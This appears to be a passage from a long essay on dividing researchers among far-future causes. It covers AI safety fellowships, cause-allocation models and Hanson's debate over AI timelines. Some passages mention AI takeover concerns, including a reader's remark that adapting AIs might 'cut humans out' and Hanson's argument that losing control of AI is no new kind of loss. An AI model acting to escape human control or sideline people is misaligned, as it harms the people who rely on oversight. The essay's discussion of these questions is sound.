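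Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded in 2012, is still open. Stanford has had an existential risk program since 2019. Other groups, such as California's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, chose to stay outside universities. An independent group doesn't need a faculty's permission to hire, but it can't award degrees, and its researchers may find it harder to be taken seriously by other academics. Futuribles kept going after it lost its funder, while the Oxford institute lost its host when it still had willing funders. A new group would be safer with more than one funder and more than one host.

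### Two thousand fellows a year

AI safety now has by far the largest training system of any cause here. It consists mostly of fellowships, which typically pay people for a few months to do research under an experienced mentor. Philanthropists cover most of the cost. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish such fellowships in 2026. Another several hundred a year may finish the 15 to 20 programs that prepare people for AI policy, though some of them may already be counted among the fellows.

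Many people want to join. Many programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If all programs accepted 3%, their 2,000 to 2,500 places would imply 67,000 to 83,000 applications. People apply to several programs, but even at five applications each, there would be 13,000 to 17,000 applicants, many times the number of people in the field. Reviewers have little time for each application and must reject many good candidates more or less at random. Yet some programs accept fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places can't be the only limit.

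MATS, the best-known of the programs, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organizations. A rough tally of several programs also came to about 80%, but the figure for all fellowships could well be lower, because MATS can choose from very strong applicants and some of the other programs are short or entirely online.

The 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the field. If 80% of this year's fellows stayed, AI safety would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people. Stephen McAleese's estimates rose from 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 233 a year. Even at the same percentage growth rate, the field would add only about 440 the following year. Some of the gap must come from people who do two or three fellowships and are counted each time. Other fellows may go on to a doctorate or to a university or company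 that McAleese's method misses. The programs have also expanded quickly, so many of the new fellows haven't had time to look for permanent work. But some of them probably won't find a job in the field.

The main shortage is of experienced researchers. Most fellows are quite junior, and someone has to supervise them when they start work. If a senior researcher can supervise three newcomers at a time, for two years each, he or she can take on an average of one and a half a year. Absorbing 1,600 newcomers a year would then require nearly 1,070 senior researchers, almost as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. Employers respond by hiring only the few juniors who can already work without much help. Research managers are especially scarce, although a good one doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher.

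The programs also train too few people for other kinds of work. Organizations struggle to find experienced heads of operations, people who understand both AI and government, and computer security specialists. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements. Most fellowships select for research ability, so someone who wants to run an organization usually has to get in through personal contacts.

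A high retention rate can also overstate how many people a program added. A program that admits only strongly committed people will keep most of them, but many would have entered the field anyway. If half of the 80% would have worked on AI safety without the program, it added 40 people for every 100 it trained. A program that took less committed people and kept only 60% could add more, if few of those 60 would have entered the field otherwise. MATS has published evidence that it substantially changes what its participants go on to do, but a program's self-assessment should get less weight than a comparison with applicants it narrowly rejected.

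### Routes into the other causes

No other cause seems to have anything comparable to AI safety fellowships. If every foresight master's program had as many graduates as Houston's, the one to two dozen programs would together produce 72 to 144 a year. The fellowships produce 14 to 35 times as many people and pay them, while master's students usually pay fees.

In biosecurity, Johns Hopkins University runs a part-time fellowship for a few dozen people a year, but most of them already have jobs in or near the field. The Stanton Foundation pays for nuclear security fellows at several universities and think tanks. The MacArthur Foundation, once one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. So few people work on digital minds or space governance that a newcomer may just have to write to them.

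Biosecurity and nuclear risk need special programs less than AI safety does. Universities already train large numbers of biologists, public health experts and specialists in international security, whereas very few taught AI safety until recently. But this training rarely covers questions about the far future, and new graduates are unlikely to get a stipend to spend three months on those questions.

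ERA, a Cambridge fellowship, used to take people working on biosecurity, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, but now concentrates on AI. So a student interested in the future but undecided about causes will find many more ways into AI than into anything else. Training programs are therefore both adding people and increasing AI's share of them. Senior people from other fields could relieve the shortage of mentors faster than any fellowship, but they would have to leave other work.

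### AI systems as extra researchers

Only people count as future thinkers here, but AI systems can do some of their work. McAleese used one to find organizations for his count. Current systems can search a large literature, build and run a simple model, check the arithmetic and draft twenty scenarios in an afternoon. By the spring of 2026, progress in AI had led AI safety organizations to look more for experienced people, which suggests that AI is taking over some of the work that junior researchers used to do. This makes each senior researcher more productive, but it may leave fewer junior jobs in which people can train to become senior researchers.

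Forecasting is the easiest part to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly compares people and language models on questions that resolve fairly soon. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101 (lower is better). The models had been improving steadily, and a straight-line projection showed them matching superforecasters in about November 2026, with a wide margin of error. On questions like these, AI forecasts are now good enough and cheap enough that adding human forecasters is hard to justify.

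A thousand copies of a good model are less useful than a thousand forecasters, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, averaging the forecasts of a thousand copies reduces the typical error by only about 5% compared with using one copy. Models also learn from existing writing, so their scenarios may well repeat its preoccupations, including AI risk, unless someone asks for something else.

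Hanson wanted young people to make up many scenarios and explore each one. AI makes it very easy to generate the scenarios, but someone still has to decide which ones deserve attention, notice what all of them leave out, and persuade a government or a company to act. Some of these tasks depend on values and trust as much as on intelligence, so they may still need people even as models improve.

These remaining tasks limit the total gain. Suppose a study takes 100 hours, with 60 spent on reading, calculating and drafting and 40 on choosing the question, judging the results and talking to the people who might use them. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the study takes 46 hours, and the researcher can finish a little over twice as many. Even if the first part took no time at all, the researcher could finish only two and a half times as many. Either gain would still be like doubling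 the number of people who think seriously about the far future, which no recruiting program has done in a single year.

Nobody knows how well AI systems or people forecast decades ahead, because it takes decades to see the results. AI may offer a way around that wait. Researchers could train a model only on texts written before, say, 1950, ask it about 1975 and 2000, and score the answers the same day. They would have to keep later knowledge out of the training texts, and the model would be weaker than current ones because much less text survives from before 1950 than current models learn from. The test could still show which kinds of questions anyone had a chance of answering 25 or 50 years in advance.

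## Choosing a rule for dividing people among causes

Judging whether AI has too large a share of future thinkers requires a rule for what its share should be. In the 2019 AI Impacts interview, Robert Long asked Hanson what share of the effective altruists who care about the long-term future should focus on AI. Hanson said that effort should be roughly proportional to a scenario's probability, with "some kicker for extremity of consequences". Someone following this rule would list scenarios, estimate how likely each one is, and divide people in the same proportions. They could later move some people toward the scenarios that turned out to be more extreme.

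Hanson wanted this adjustment to be cautious because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is before exploring it. A scenario's importance depends on how much is at stake and on how much early work could affect the outcome, and these can be very different. He gave the example of asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, where the stakes were enormous but nothing they did would have helped.

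A little statistics supports him. Suppose that after a quick look, one scenario seems 100 times as important as a typical scenario with the same probability. Part of that difference is real and part is error. If *σ* is the typical real variation among scenarios and *τ* is the typical error of a quick look, both on a logarithmic scale and both following bell curves, the best guess is that the scenario is more important by a factor of

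100^(*σ*² / (*σ*² + *τ*²)).

If the error is as large as the real variation, the factor is 10. If the error is three times as large, the factor is only 1.6, which is the kind of small addition Hanson had in mind. But if further study cuts the error to a third of the real variation and the scenario still looks 100 times as important, the factor is 63. So the addition should be small for unstudied scenarios and can be very large for well-studied ones.

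The rule works badly when the stakes are obvious from the start. Nobody needs to explore a scenario in which everyone dies to know that it is worse than one in which offices disappear. If offices have a 50% chance of disappearing and a deadly pandemic has a 1% chance of happening, dividing people by probability alone would put fifty times as many people on offices as on the pandemic. Hanson could fairly reply that we still don't know how much anyone can do about the pandemic, but that makes the pandemic's importance more uncertain and hardly justifies treating it like the offices.

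### When proportional shares are right

To see when a proportional split is best, let *w* be a cause's weight, which is its probability times its stakes times the influence that people working on it could have. Let *x* be the number of people on it. If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of *x* adds the same amount of value, and the total to maximize is

*w*₁ ln *x*₁ + *w*₂ ln *x*₂ + *w*₃ ln *x*₃ + …

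for a fixed number of people. At the best split, the last person in each cause adds the same amount, because otherwise moving someone would raise the total. The last person adds about *w*/*x*, so *w*/*x* has to be equal everywhere, which means that *x* is proportional to *w*. Hanson's rule is therefore right if returns are logarithmic and the causes have similar stakes and allow similar influence, so that only their probabilities differ.

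Returns might diminish more slowly than that. Suppose that *x* people produce *w* times *x*^*a*, with *a* between 0 and 1. The last person then adds *a* × *w* × *x*^(*a* − 1), and making this equal across causes gives

*x* proportional to *w*^(1/(1 − *a*)).

With *a* = 0.5, four times as many people achieve twice as much, and *x* is proportional to the square of *w*. Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. If the value is *w* × (1 − 1/*x*), doubling the number of people halves what remains to be done, and *x* is proportional to the square root of *w*.

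The table divides 1,000 people among four causes with weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The figures are rounded.

| Value of *x* people | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.15 | Weight 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *w* × (1 − 1/*x*) | 370 | 262 | 203 | 166 |
| *w* × ln *x* | 500 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| *w* × *x*^0.5 | 725 | 181 | 65 | 29 |
| *w* × *x*^0.8 | 967 | 30 | 2 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row, yet the largest cause gets anywhere from 37% to 97% of the people. So the shape of the return curve matters as much as the weights. Two people could agree on how likely and how bad every scenario is and still disagree about whether one cause should have a third of the field or nearly all of it. People often argue about the weights but rarely say which return curve they are assuming.

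Nobody has measured the curve for work on the far future, so a split may be based on the wrong one. Using the logarithmic split when *a* is really 0.5 is equivalent to losing 64 of the 1,000 people. Using the split for *a* = 0.5 when returns are really logarithmic is equivalent to losing 134. In this example, spreading people too evenly loses about half as much as concentrating them too much. That is a decent argument for proportional shares when the curve is unknown, though other weights or curves could give a different answer.

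Another advantage of proportional shares is that they don't depend on how finely someone divides the causes. Under the logarithmic rule, splitting the largest cause into two halves with weights of 0.25 each leaves their combined total at 500 people. With *a* = 0.5, the same split reduces the total from 725 to 568. Anyone using *a* = 0.5 would therefore have to decide whether, for example, natural and engineered pandemics are one cause or two before knowing how many people should work on them. The sensible test is whether adding people to one makes the next person on the other less useful.

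### Placing one more person

In practice, a student chooses one career and a funder chooses the next grant, and nobody assigns all 1,000 people from scratch. The student and the funder should each pick the cause where the next person adds the most. That is the cause with the largest *w*/*x* if returns are logarithmic, or the largest *w*/*x*^(1 − *a*) if returns are proportional to *x*^*a*.

Suppose the four causes currently have 700, 150, 100 and 50 people. The last two columns give the value of adding one person to each cause, compared with adding one to the largest cause.

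| Weight | People now | Logarithmic returns | *a* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 700 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 100 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | 50 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The smallest cause is the best one to join if returns are logarithmic, but the worst if *a* = 0.5. So advice such as "go where few people are working" depends on the unstated assumption that returns diminish quickly.

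The rule for one person also works when the total number of people is far too small, because it doesn't require anyone to know the ideal total. However, it can go wrong when many people use it at once. If a thousand students all read the table and join the smallest cause, that cause will soon have far too many people. To avoid this, each student would need to know what the others are about to do.

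### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually choose causes with a three-factor test. EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* lists the factors as scope (often called "importance"), neglectedness and tractability. A cause does well if solving it would do a lot of good, few people are already working on it, and extra work makes progress on it.

The test is more precise than it sounds, because the factors can be defined so that they multiply to give the value of one more person:

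- Importance is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the number of percentage points solved per 1% increase in people.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person increases the number of people.

Suppose that solving problem A completely is worth 1,000 units and 10,000 people work on it, while solving problem B is worth 100 units and 100 people work on it. Adding 1% more people to either problem solves another 0.1% of it. On A, that takes 100 people and gains 1 unit, or 0.01 units per person. On B, it takes one person and gains 0.1 units. An additional person therefore does ten times as much good on B, even though B is a tenth as important.

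Neglectedness is proportional to 1/*x*, so if tractability stays the same as a cause grows, the value of one more person is proportional to *w*/*x*, which is the logarithmic rule again. The test works for other return curves only if someone estimates tractability separately at each size. Most people who use it give a cause a single tractability score and so assume logarithmic returns, usually without meaning to.

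How neglected a cause looks also depends on who is counted. Switching from the strict definition to the middling one makes biosecurity look five times less neglected. A cause may also have few people because many others looked at it and sensibly gave up. The test allows for this through tractability, but someone excited to find a neglected cause may not ask why so few people work on it.

People can also easily count crowding twice. If you've already worked out what the next researcher on asteroids would accomplish, you've taken the existing researchers into account, so you shouldn't add a bonus because there are only a few of them. One commenter on the EA Forum says, while admitting it's an exaggeration, that the concept of neglectedness "has been a disaster for EA". The commenter would rather people ask directly how important a cause is and how much the next bit of work would achieve, and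 use neglectedness at most to scan thousands of possible causes quickly. This seems right, although for a scenario nobody has explored, the number of people working on it may be nearly all the evidence there is.

### Twenty people and two approaches

Philosophers of science have studied the related problem of how to divide researchers among rival ways of answering one question. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a ruler who can assign every scientist to a project. If one approach is slightly more promising, scientists who consider only the merits of the approaches will all choose it, and nobody will work on the other. The ruler would do better to keep some people on the less promising approach in case it turns out to be right.

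Kitcher's real examples include continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had what looked like rigorous proof that no force was strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the idea anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off than if everyone had followed the evidence available at the time.

In the simplest version of his model, *n* people on an approach succeed with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the best chance the approach could ever have and *k* measures how quickly it responds to more people. Kitcher assumes that the two approaches can't both succeed, so their chances simply add up. With *N* people in all, the best number to put on the more promising approach is

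*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

With 20 people, *k* = 1/5, and best chances of 0.6 and 0.3, the formula gives 11.7, so the best split is 12 to 8.

| People on the better approach | People on the other | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0 | 59% |
| 19 | 1 | 64% |
| 15 | 5 | 76% |
| 12 | 8 | 78.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 78% |

Moving the first person from the crowded approach to the other one helps a lot. As the twentieth person on the crowded approach, they added a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of success, while on the other approach they add more than five points. But near the best split, the exact numbers barely matter, since 10 to 10 is almost as good as 12 to 8. A funder who can't tell whether a neglected approach should get 30% or 50% of the people can still be confident that it should get some.

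Diversity isn't always worthwhile, though. In the same example, the first four people should all take the better approach, and only the fifth should start on the other. So in a field of three people, it may be right for all of them to study the same thing.

Kitcher's model fits the far future imperfectly, in that his approaches compete to answer one question, while someone who prevents a pandemic and someone who prevents a nuclear war can both succeed. Scenarios fit it better, because if two of them exclude each other, at most one will happen and the preparations for the other will be partly wasted. The model also assumes that scientists know each approach's chances of success and can recognize a correct answer, and neither is true of people who study the far future.

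### Prizes, and fields that are hard to start

Scientists choose their own projects, so Kitcher asked whether ambition could divide them well among approaches. Suppose that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and everyone working on the successful approach is equally likely to be the winner. A crowded approach then becomes less attractive, because each person there has a smaller chance of the prize. In the example with 20 people, they would keep switching until 15 were on the better approach and 5 on the other. This gives a 76% chance of success, compared with 59% if they ignored each other's choices.

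Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. A second discovery of the same thing usually benefits society very little, so rewarding only the first discoverer discourages people from crowding into one project.

The priority rule works less well for studying the future. Nobody can confirm in 2027 that a description of the world of 2100 is correct, so rewards have to come from people who find it convincing now. Those people often work on the same cause, and they may reward agreement instead of discovery. The rule also gives no reward for a second study, which can be very valuable when nobody can check the first or when first successes are often false. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) makes a similar objection about science in general, arguing that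 the case for the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated.

Kitcher's other return curve matters more for neglected causes. On this curve, an approach's chance of success rises slowly at first, faster once enough people work on it, and then levels off. Suppose each approach needs eight people to reach its full chance of success, which is again 60% for one and 30% for the other. If all 20 people are on the better approach, each has a 3% chance of the prize. Someone who leaves alone has only a 1.3% chance, so nobody leaves, even though a 12 to 8 split would raise the overall chance of success from 60% to 90%. If three people leave together, each has a 3.2% chance, so leaving is worthwhile. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors can help, because their students move with them.

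The rule for placing one more person can fail badly in a new field because it compares what one person would add, and one person may add almost nothing even where eight would transform the subject. A funder who wants people to work on space governance or digital minds may have to pay for a small group at once. But anyone whose field has produced nothing so far can also argue that it needs a few more people.

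### Mavericks and followers

Kitcher's scientists know what each approach is worth before they choose. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, built a computer simulation in which scientists have to find out. The possible approaches to a topic form a grid of 10,201 squares. Most squares are worthless, but two hills contain the valuable ones. Simulated scientists start in random worthless squares and move around according to one of three rules:

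- Independents ignore everyone else and try to climb.
- Followers prefer squares that others have already explored.
- Mavericks prefer squares that nobody has explored.

Mavericks did far better than the others. A population of 400 explored 90% of the valuable squares in 200 rounds, while 400 followers had explored 17% after 1,000 rounds. Adding 10 mavericks to 400 followers raised the figure to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought this increase was partly because mavericks led followers to better squares. They also assumed that mavericks require more resources, and concluded that a field should have many followers and a few mavericks.

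*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson 2015) reports two serious mistakes in the code. Followers were supposed to move to an explored square only if it was better than their own, but the code also moved them if it was equally good, so in the worthless region they moved back and forth between two squares forever. The other mistake made independents stand still 98% of the time there.

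With the mistakes fixed, the results changed a lot. The table gives the share of valuable squares that 200 scientists explored in 200 rounds.

| Rule | Share explored |
| --- | --- |
| Independents | 84% |
| Mavericks | 51% |
| Followers | 29% |

Mavericks no longer helped followers. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable squares on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. Everything the mixed population gained came from squares that the mavericks explored themselves.

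Alexander and colleagues also tried a landscape in which the value of each belief depends on the scientist's other beliefs. When those dependencies were random, copying other people's successful changes made no real difference to the final result. When they followed a regular pattern, copying cut the time needed by about half or more. So whether scientists should learn from each other depends on the shape of the landscape, which real researchers don't know.

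Other philosophers have kept changing the model. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the original results to implausible modeling choices and describes an alternative in which a mix of explorers and followers can help. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reports that the original results could be reproduced in another programming language, but that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow can matter a lot. These simulations make it plausible that a field in which everyone follows everyone else will miss things, but I wouldn't base a funder's budget on any of them, and it would be a mistake to take a number such as "10% mavericks" from them.

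Better evidence may be on the way. In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) point out that people have argued about the best mix using models but haven't been able to test it empirically. They have built a community of some ten thousand AI research agents, in which agents playing mavericks, followers and skeptics compete for computing power. They can change the mix and run the community again, whereas no human funder can rerun a decade with twice as many risk-takers. They haven't published that comparison yet. In one early result, a judge assigned to reward boldness scored proposals about twelve points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges did, so either bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh.

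The agents were trying to improve the training of language models, where results can be measured fairly soon. An experiment like this could show which mix leads to good ideas in that kind of research. It would be less informative about people who write scenarios for the year 2100, since nobody can yet score their work.

### What exploring a neglected scenario is worth

The rules for dividing people among causes all need weights, and nobody has weights for most scenarios. Exploring a scenario can be worthwhile even if it probably doesn't matter, because people can change causes once they know whether it does.

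We can add a fifth scenario, which nobody has studied, to the earlier example of 1,000 people and four causes with *a* = 0.5. It has a 90% chance of not mattering and a 10% chance of having a weight of 0.5, the same as the biggest cause. Its expected weight is 0.05, so without any exploration it would get just 7 people. If someone found out that it mattered, it should get 420 people.

Knowing in advance whether the scenario matters raises the expected total by almost 3% compared with dividing people by the average weight. It would be worth using up to 53 of the 1,000 people to find out, more than seven times as many as the scenario would get on its average weight. If the chance that it matters is 1% instead of 10%, it is worth using only about 6.

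This supports Hanson's call for more scenarios. It also helps explain why his small addition for extremity isn't a permanent policy, since exploring is meant to find the few scenarios that deserve far more people than their probability suggests.

This calculation is optimistic, however, because it assumes that exploration gives a clear answer and that people then move. Someone who has spent three years on a scenario has an incentive to report that it needs more study, since their expertise and next grant depend on it. People can also invent any number of scenarios, and assigning 6 people to each of a hundred would occupy more than half of the field. Exploring in stages takes less work, with one person spending a month on each of a hundred scenarios, a few people spending a year on the best ten, and larger groups studying only those that still look important. Some good scenarios will fail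 the first stage because their importance isn't visible after a month, but the alternative is to study very few scenarios at all.

### Comparing projects instead of causes

All of this assumes that everyone working on a given cause does equally useful work. *Doing Prioritization Better*, a forum post from April 2025, distinguishes between ranking causes, ranking projects within one cause, and ranking projects across all causes. Ranking projects across causes takes more work, but it is closer to the decision a donor or job seeker faces.

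The case for it is that projects within a cause vary so much. An essay on The Nonlinear Library podcast argues that the best project in an area is likely many times as good as the median one, and warns against assuming that any job in an important cause must be important. Suppose the median project in cause A is twice as good as the median one in cause B, and in each cause the top tenth of projects are at least ten times as good as the median. If the values follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a random project from B has a 39% chance of being better than a random one from A. Choosing between two such projects by cause alone would therefore pick the better one 61% of the time, only slightly more often than a coin toss would. *Taking prioritisation within EA seriously* similarly argues that someone's precise career path matters a great deal for their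 impact.

Some donors now pay others to compare options across causes. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that pools donations and divides them among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. But the money goes to other giving funds that each work within one cause, so dividing it is still partly a choice among causes.

Comparing projects is also difficult because the most promising estimate is often the one with the biggest error. If 100 projects are equally good and estimates of their value are typically off by a factor of two, the best-looking one will seem between five and six times as good as it really is. The errors are probably larger for the far future than for bed nets, so a ranking across causes can put the projects people understand least at the top. If the person making the ranking distrusts all speculative estimates, bed nets will always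 rank first.

A list of projects also leaves out scenarios that nobody has explored, since nobody has proposed projects for them. And people can't change subjects with every new estimate. A biologist who spends six years learning to detect pathogens is choosing a cause, whatever project comes first. It makes sense to compare causes when deciding what to train for or which new field to start, and to compare projects when deciding on a grant or a job.

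## Testing AI's share against the rule

The weight of AI risk is the probability of a catastrophe, times its stakes, times how much difference people working on it can make. Hanson's case in 2019 relied mostly on the third factor, since he thought AI was still too far away for anyone to do much about it.

### The argument for waiting

Hanson told AI Impacts that people should usually leave a problem alone until it takes a concrete form, because they will know more about it by then and can meanwhile work on something else or save the money. When Bergal mentioned that many researchers wanted to build a field in advance, Hanson replied that nobody in the year 1000 could have founded a useful field of nuclear war studies. He thought the time it takes to build a field should roughly match the time left until someone needs it.

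The gain from waiting depends on the length of the wait. At 5% interest, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century but only $1.4 million in seven years. Hanson based his estimate of at least a century on how far experienced AI researchers said their own specialties had come in the past 20 years. When asked directly for a date, researchers often said 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted those answers because people tend to be overconfident about distant, abstract things.

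Hanson accepted that the argument fails if AI might arrive in one sudden jump. If the average wait is 200 years but the jump could come in any year, there is a 0.5% chance each year and almost a 10% chance within 20 years. If AI needs thousands of small advances instead, the wait may be about 10% longer or shorter, and the chance of AI within 20 years is practically zero. Hanson thought small advances were much more likely, because they account for most progress in other technologies and even the most cited papers receive only a small part of all citations.

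Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* that the citation figures don't rule out sudden breakthroughs. Nobody knew how close mathematicians were to proving the Poincaré conjecture until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. Byrnes also thought gradual progress could be dangerous. If advanced AI takes *N* years to build and making it safe takes *N* + 5, it will arrive five years too early, however large *N* is. He added that the world can abandon a dangerous line of research fairly easily when it is decades from success, but hardly at all once someone has posted the finished program online.

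### Where the forecasts stand

AI has progressed far faster than Hanson expected. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #189* that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing per problem. AI's progress had already surprised programmers. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer".

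Forecasts of human-level AI still differ by almost two decades. The table compares three of them:

- The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.
- Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave his estimate in a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.
- In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety.

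| Who | Milestone | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Summit attendees | AI could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 |

The milestones differ, and the panel's dates apply only if AI reaches its milestone this century. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematics results. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

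Even the latest of these dates is 24 years away. AI safety took about 15 years to grow from a small group to more than a thousand people. The time needed to build the field now roughly matches the time left, which was Hanson's condition. He also told AI Impacts that he had no objection to preparing for AI built with current methods if human-level AI was likely enough within 20 years. I think the argument for waiting fails by its own standard in 2026, at least as a reason to postpone the whole subject.

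Waiting for human-level AI before starting would leave very little time. In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI that is clearly smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 50% chance that it will take less than four years and a 25% chance that it will take less than one.

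The best remaining argument on the other side is that AI will affect the world slowly even if it improves quickly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the writer Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that even a capable AI would face so many obstacles that its effects on society would take decades. This is a good reason to doubt predictions that human labor will become unnecessary in a year or two, but a weaker reason to neglect AI risk, since people who think about the far future look well beyond the next few decades. Narayanan also says he is glad that people are researching these dangers.

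Will MacAskill, a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, used to doubt that we live at an especially important moment in history, because any given moment is unlikely to be the crucial one and long-run trends have been stable. He told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he had since been comparing this kind of reasoning with that of people who study the details. He found that the second group did better on COVID-19, solar power and AI, so he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He admits that he kept no formal score and that superforecasters disagree with him.

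In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson writes that recent events haven't taught us much more about the social effects of future AI. He thinks most of the problems people associate with AI are problems with the future in general, and that AI may only make them arrive sooner. If so, he adds, there is less point in studying AI in particular. But if AI brought a problem forward from 2300 to 2040, we would have much less time to solve it.

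### The other nineteen chapters

Byrnes was puzzled by Hanson's idea for a book with only one chapter in twenty on AI risk and asked what the other nineteen would cover. He could see only two kinds of future, one in which technological progress stops forever and one in which people eventually build AI that becomes central to everything they do. He thought the second was more likely, so he would spend most of the chapters on the risks and opportunities of AI and on life after it arrives, with a few on disasters such as nuclear winter or plagues. Even a world run by brain emulations would belong to the second kind, because he expected the emulations to invent AI.

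Hanson wanted a book of scenarios, with the opportunities and uncertainties of each. A reader suggested that *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, was already that book. About 20 of its 22 chapters are on large risks, and one of those is on AI. But a list of disasters covers only part of what Hanson wanted. The book also doesn't answer Byrnes, because a chapter on pandemics or totalitarian government would now have to include a lot about AI.

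Hanson's work partly supports Byrnes. In a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, Hanson listed brain emulations as one type of AI that might reach human-level abilities first, so by his own classification *The Age of Em* is about AI, though not mainly about AI risk. His newer subject, cultural drift, also involves AI. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a talk in which he argued that competition between cultures used to weed out harmful changes. There are now far fewer separate cultures, and less famine and war to select among them, so harmful changes can spread and last. In October 2026 Hanson warned that civilizations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless we find another way to make them adapt.

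AI is one possible way. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson says he is a bit more optimistic about cultural drift if human-level AI or emulations arrive before our civilization falls. People resist letting capitalism run more of their own lives but might let it shape the culture of AIs, which would restore strong competition. A reader objected that the obvious way for such AIs to adapt would be to cut humans out altogether. In either case, the course of cultural drift, Hanson's main alternative to AI risk, now depends heavily on AI.

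AI is the setting of many scenarios, but AI catastrophes are only one group of them. Keeping AI under control and working out who owns the asteroids should count as separate causes, even if AI makes both urgent, because a thousand more people working on the first would hardly reduce the value of one more person working on the second. In an interview with Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and thinks that nobody can study its economics without also studying its effects on politics and public opinion. That may be true of the research, but someone dividing people among causes still has to separate the subjects.

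The choice greatly affects AI's measured share. In the middle of the strict ranges for 2026, about 1,650 people work on AI risk and 710 on everything else, which gives AI 70%. If a quarter of the 1,650 study dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons and we count them under the danger instead of under AI, AI's share falls to 52%. If we leave them under AI and also move half of the 710 there because AI would transform their subject, it rises to 85%. The two fractions are made up, but people do the same work in all three cases.

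The narrower count fits Hanson's complaint better. He wanted people to explore different scenarios, so his complaint would apply to twenty chapters about how AI might kill everyone, but not to twenty about very different worlds with AI in them.

### Would our descendants be any better?

Long suggested to Hanson that AI deserves a large share because it alone might destroy everything of value. Hanson called this hyperbole, since anything that kills everybody destroys all the value that comes from Earth. He also denied that losing control of AI would be a new kind of loss. Human values have already changed enormously, each generation has failed to control the next, and he saw nothing to stop our descendants from becoming as different from us as AIs might. He compared this change to a random walk, which can go arbitrarily far given enough time.

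In September 2026, Hanson made a moral argument from the same idea in *Beware Othering AIs*. He says that people treat AIs as barbarians who will kill us unless we enslave them, but that we are raising AIs in our own culture, as we raise children. He recalls that defenders of American slavery also claimed that freed slaves would kill everyone. Some people who fear AI probably do reason this way. They may also assume too easily that all AIs would unite against humans, since clever people don't unite against everyone else.

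The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that there is a tension here, but questions whether fearing an uncontrolled other is always the bad kind of othering. A reader of Hanson's post replied more simply that children can't become unimaginably smarter than their parents. We also know roughly what human children will be like because they inherit human brains. An AI learns much of our culture but is made by a very different process, so Hanson's comparison of AIs to children needs more evidence than he gives.

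The speed of drift also matters, because people alive today wouldn't see slow drift but might live through fast drift, or die in it. The distance covered by a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps. If human values take one step per 25-year generation, they move about 6.3 steps' distance in a thousand years. Digital minds that took one step of the same size every year would move that far in 40 years. Hanson can hardly dismiss this possibility, since *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* considers an economy of such minds that doubles every few months or faster.

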